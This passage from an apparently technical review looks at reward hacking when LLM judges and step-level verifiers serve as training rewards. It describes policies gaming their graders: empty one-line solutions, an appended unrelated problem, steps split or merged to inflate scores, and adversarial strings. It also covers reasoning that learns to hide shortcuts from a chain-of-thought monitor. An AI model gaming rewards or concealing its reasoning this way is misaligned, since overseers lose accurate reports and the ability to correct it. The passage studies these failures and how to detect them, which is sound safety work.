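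The answer-only judges' lead may not reflect better stories. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best-rated policies, it rated the story from the policy trained with an answer-only judge higher in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best-rated policy began with the same line.

### Why the two studies disagree

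The studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Qwen3-32B, answers at once |
| Family of the trained judges | Different from the gold evaluator | Same as the gold evaluator |
| Training of reasoning judges | Gold evaluator's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on verdicts only |
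| Format | Mostly scores for single responses | Pairwise verdicts |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |

Liu's test without the gold evaluator's reasoning offers a partial explanation for why Raychev's reasoning judges had no particular advantage. The reasoning judges in Liu's test learned only from scores, and policies exploited them as they did the answer-only judges. Raychev's reasoning judges were trained in a similar way, learning only from verdicts.

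The same test doesn't explain why Raychev's answer-only judges did well, since all of Liu's answer-only judges led to severe hacking. Raychev's shorter training may be part of the reason. Liu's runs had more than twice as many steps and used more responses per step, so Raychev's policies had less opportunity to find an exploit and start using it widely. Online DPO also keeps the policy near its starting point, but this is a weaker explanation because KL penalties did not help in Liu's study, and the loosest setting in Raychev's gave the highest gold rating.

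In both studies, the winning judges were the ones most like the gold evaluator, which could explain why it gave the highest ratings to the policies they trained. Liu's gold evaluator reasons at length, and the winning judges were trained on its reasoning. Raychev's gold evaluator answers immediately and comes from the same model family as the winning judges. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result but did not test it. To test it, people would have to compare outputs from both kinds of training without knowing which judge had trained each policy.

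The two studies are therefore a poor basis for preferring either kind of judge as a reward, though both suggest that accuracy on fixed data is not enough to choose one. Computing requirements may decide some cases, because a reasoning judge must write out its reasoning for every response the policy produces. Liu's team used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long.

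### Step-level verifiers as rewards

Maths has answer keys, which show failures that a gold evaluator could miss. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2024 AIME problems, with the verifier's score as the only reward.

| Verifier | Reward | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but wrong solutions |
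| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One opening sentence with no maths |

The Qwen result follows from using a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. A solution that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong step to lower that score. The Skywork verifier estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so the policy had to write something that looked like progress to earn a high score.

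To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the maths. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rewording cut it to 0.472, so style accounts for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but since accuracy stayed near zero on the training problems, it probably didn't come from correct solutions either. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores of a larger Skywork verifier, so a style test before training can miss a weakness that the policy later finds.

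Direct attacks on the verifiers also poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit them in training. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the small Skywork verifier, the strings raised the average score on unseen solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. Qwen's verifier resisted the same attack, but the policy exploited that verifier within 100 training steps. In training, a policy can change the whole solution instead of only adding a string to it.

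These runs were a harsh test because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, which left few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce. Rahman and colleagues used a stronger policy and a step-level verifier that writes out its checks. They got better results than with an answer key, but only after fixing three kinds of reward hacking.

At first, the reward was the verifier's final verdict on the whole output. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem it could solve. The verifier graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. With step-level verifiers, this took 50 to 100 training steps. With a judge that gave only a final verdict, training looked normal until about step 400 and then suddenly collapsed.

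Another version of the reward gave credit for the share of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

The policy responded by splitting simple arithmetic into more steps. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later. If both solutions contain one wrong step and fail the final verdict, the shorter one earns 0.4 × 18/19 = 0.379 and the longer one earns 0.4 × 38/39 = 0.390. GRPO can magnify even this small difference because it divides the differences within a group of responses by their standard deviation. If the whole group fails, tiny differences in the share of correct steps determine the entire update.

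A third version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then put its whole solution into a single step, because one step marked correct earned the full step reward.

The remedy was to give no reward unless the output contained exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. For outputs that met these rules, the reward was the verifier's final verdict, which it gave after checking the steps. A more selective method reinforced only correct steps in above-average solutions and discouraged only wrong steps in below-average ones. It raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%, but solutions kept getting longer when there was no penalty on the number of steps.

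The verifier also worked better as a reward when it wrote out its checks. The policy reached 41.1% with the verifier that explained each verdict, 34.0% with one that only labeled the steps, 33.5% with one that gave only a final verdict, and 29.7% with random rewards. The verifier that explained its verdicts was slightly worse at finding errors on ProcessBench, though, scoring 65.7 against 67.5. It had learned from checks written by a larger model, so the policy's improvement fits Liu's finding that imitating a stronger judge's reasoning matters. Here, though, an answer key confirmed that the policy had improved.

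### Rewards that reach the policy's reasoning

Many policies write out private reasoning before they answer the user. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety, because people can monitor it for signs of bad intent. But if a reward depends on the reasoning, the policy may learn to write reasoning that scores well but doesn't reveal what it is doing.

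Suppose a developer penalizes a policy whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as copying the expected answers from a test file. Before the penalty, the policy takes 120 shortcuts and mentions 100 of them. Afterwards it still takes 120 but mentions only 30, so most of them are now harder to detect. The 70% drop in mentioned shortcuts looks like a success unless the developer also checks the outputs for shortcuts.

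Reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even if no reward depends on it. The UK AI Security Institute considers that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems, but it has identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. The techniques depend on properties such as text-based reasoning, which new systems may lack.

A step-level verifier needs particular care in training because it scores intermediate steps. If those steps are part of the product, as in a proof or a worked solution for a student, the reward has to cover them. If they are private reasoning, it is safer to reward only the final output and use a separate monitor to check the reasoning. The monitor's scores should not enter the reward, even indirectly, because a developer who repeatedly picks the training run with the fewest flags is also selecting for reasoning that avoids flags.

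### What to watch during training

The most useful warning sign is a growing gap between the reward and results on held-out checks, even if those results only stay flat. If answers can be checked, the developer can set aside 200 prompts before training and test the policy on them every 50 steps. If they can't, people can compare responses from the trained and starting policies without knowing which is which.

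Using the same prompts each time makes a real decline easier to detect. Suppose the policy got 120 of the 200 answers right at step 200 but only 104 at step 400, with 26 answers going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the policy's underlying accuracy had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The developer should then return to the saved version with the best held-out results. Early success is weak reassurance, because Rahman's judge lasted 400 steps before it collapsed and the training runs with a calibrated decision model were only 100 steps long.

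Changes in length and style often show what the policy is exploiting. The average length, number of steps, refusal rate and share of responses with the same opening line are easy to log, and would have revealed the refusals in Liu's study, the one-sentence solutions in Tiwari's and the repeated openings in Raychev's. When one of these measures drifts, rewording 50 high-scoring outputs and scoring them again can show how much of the reward depends on style.

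However, stable length does not rule out reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

An evaluator not used in training gives another check. It should come from a different model family than the training evaluator and preferably be a different type, such as a scalar reward model when a generative judge supplies the reward. A reward model related to the policy may work better for training, but it is a poor choice for this check. If agreement between the two evaluators falls from 85% of pairs at the start to 70%, at least one of them has become less reliable on the policy's new outputs. People should label some of the disputed pairs to find out which.

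Agreement between evaluators is less informative, because outputs that misled Liu's gold evaluator also misled GPT-4.1, so someone has to read the outputs. If 10% of them contain an exploit, a random sample of 30 will miss it about 4% of the time. Reading the ten highest-scoring outputs as well can reveal an exploit while it is still rare. The developer can then add the outputs that contain it, correctly labeled, to the evaluator's training data before resuming training, since better instructions alone did not prevent Liu's judge from being exploited.
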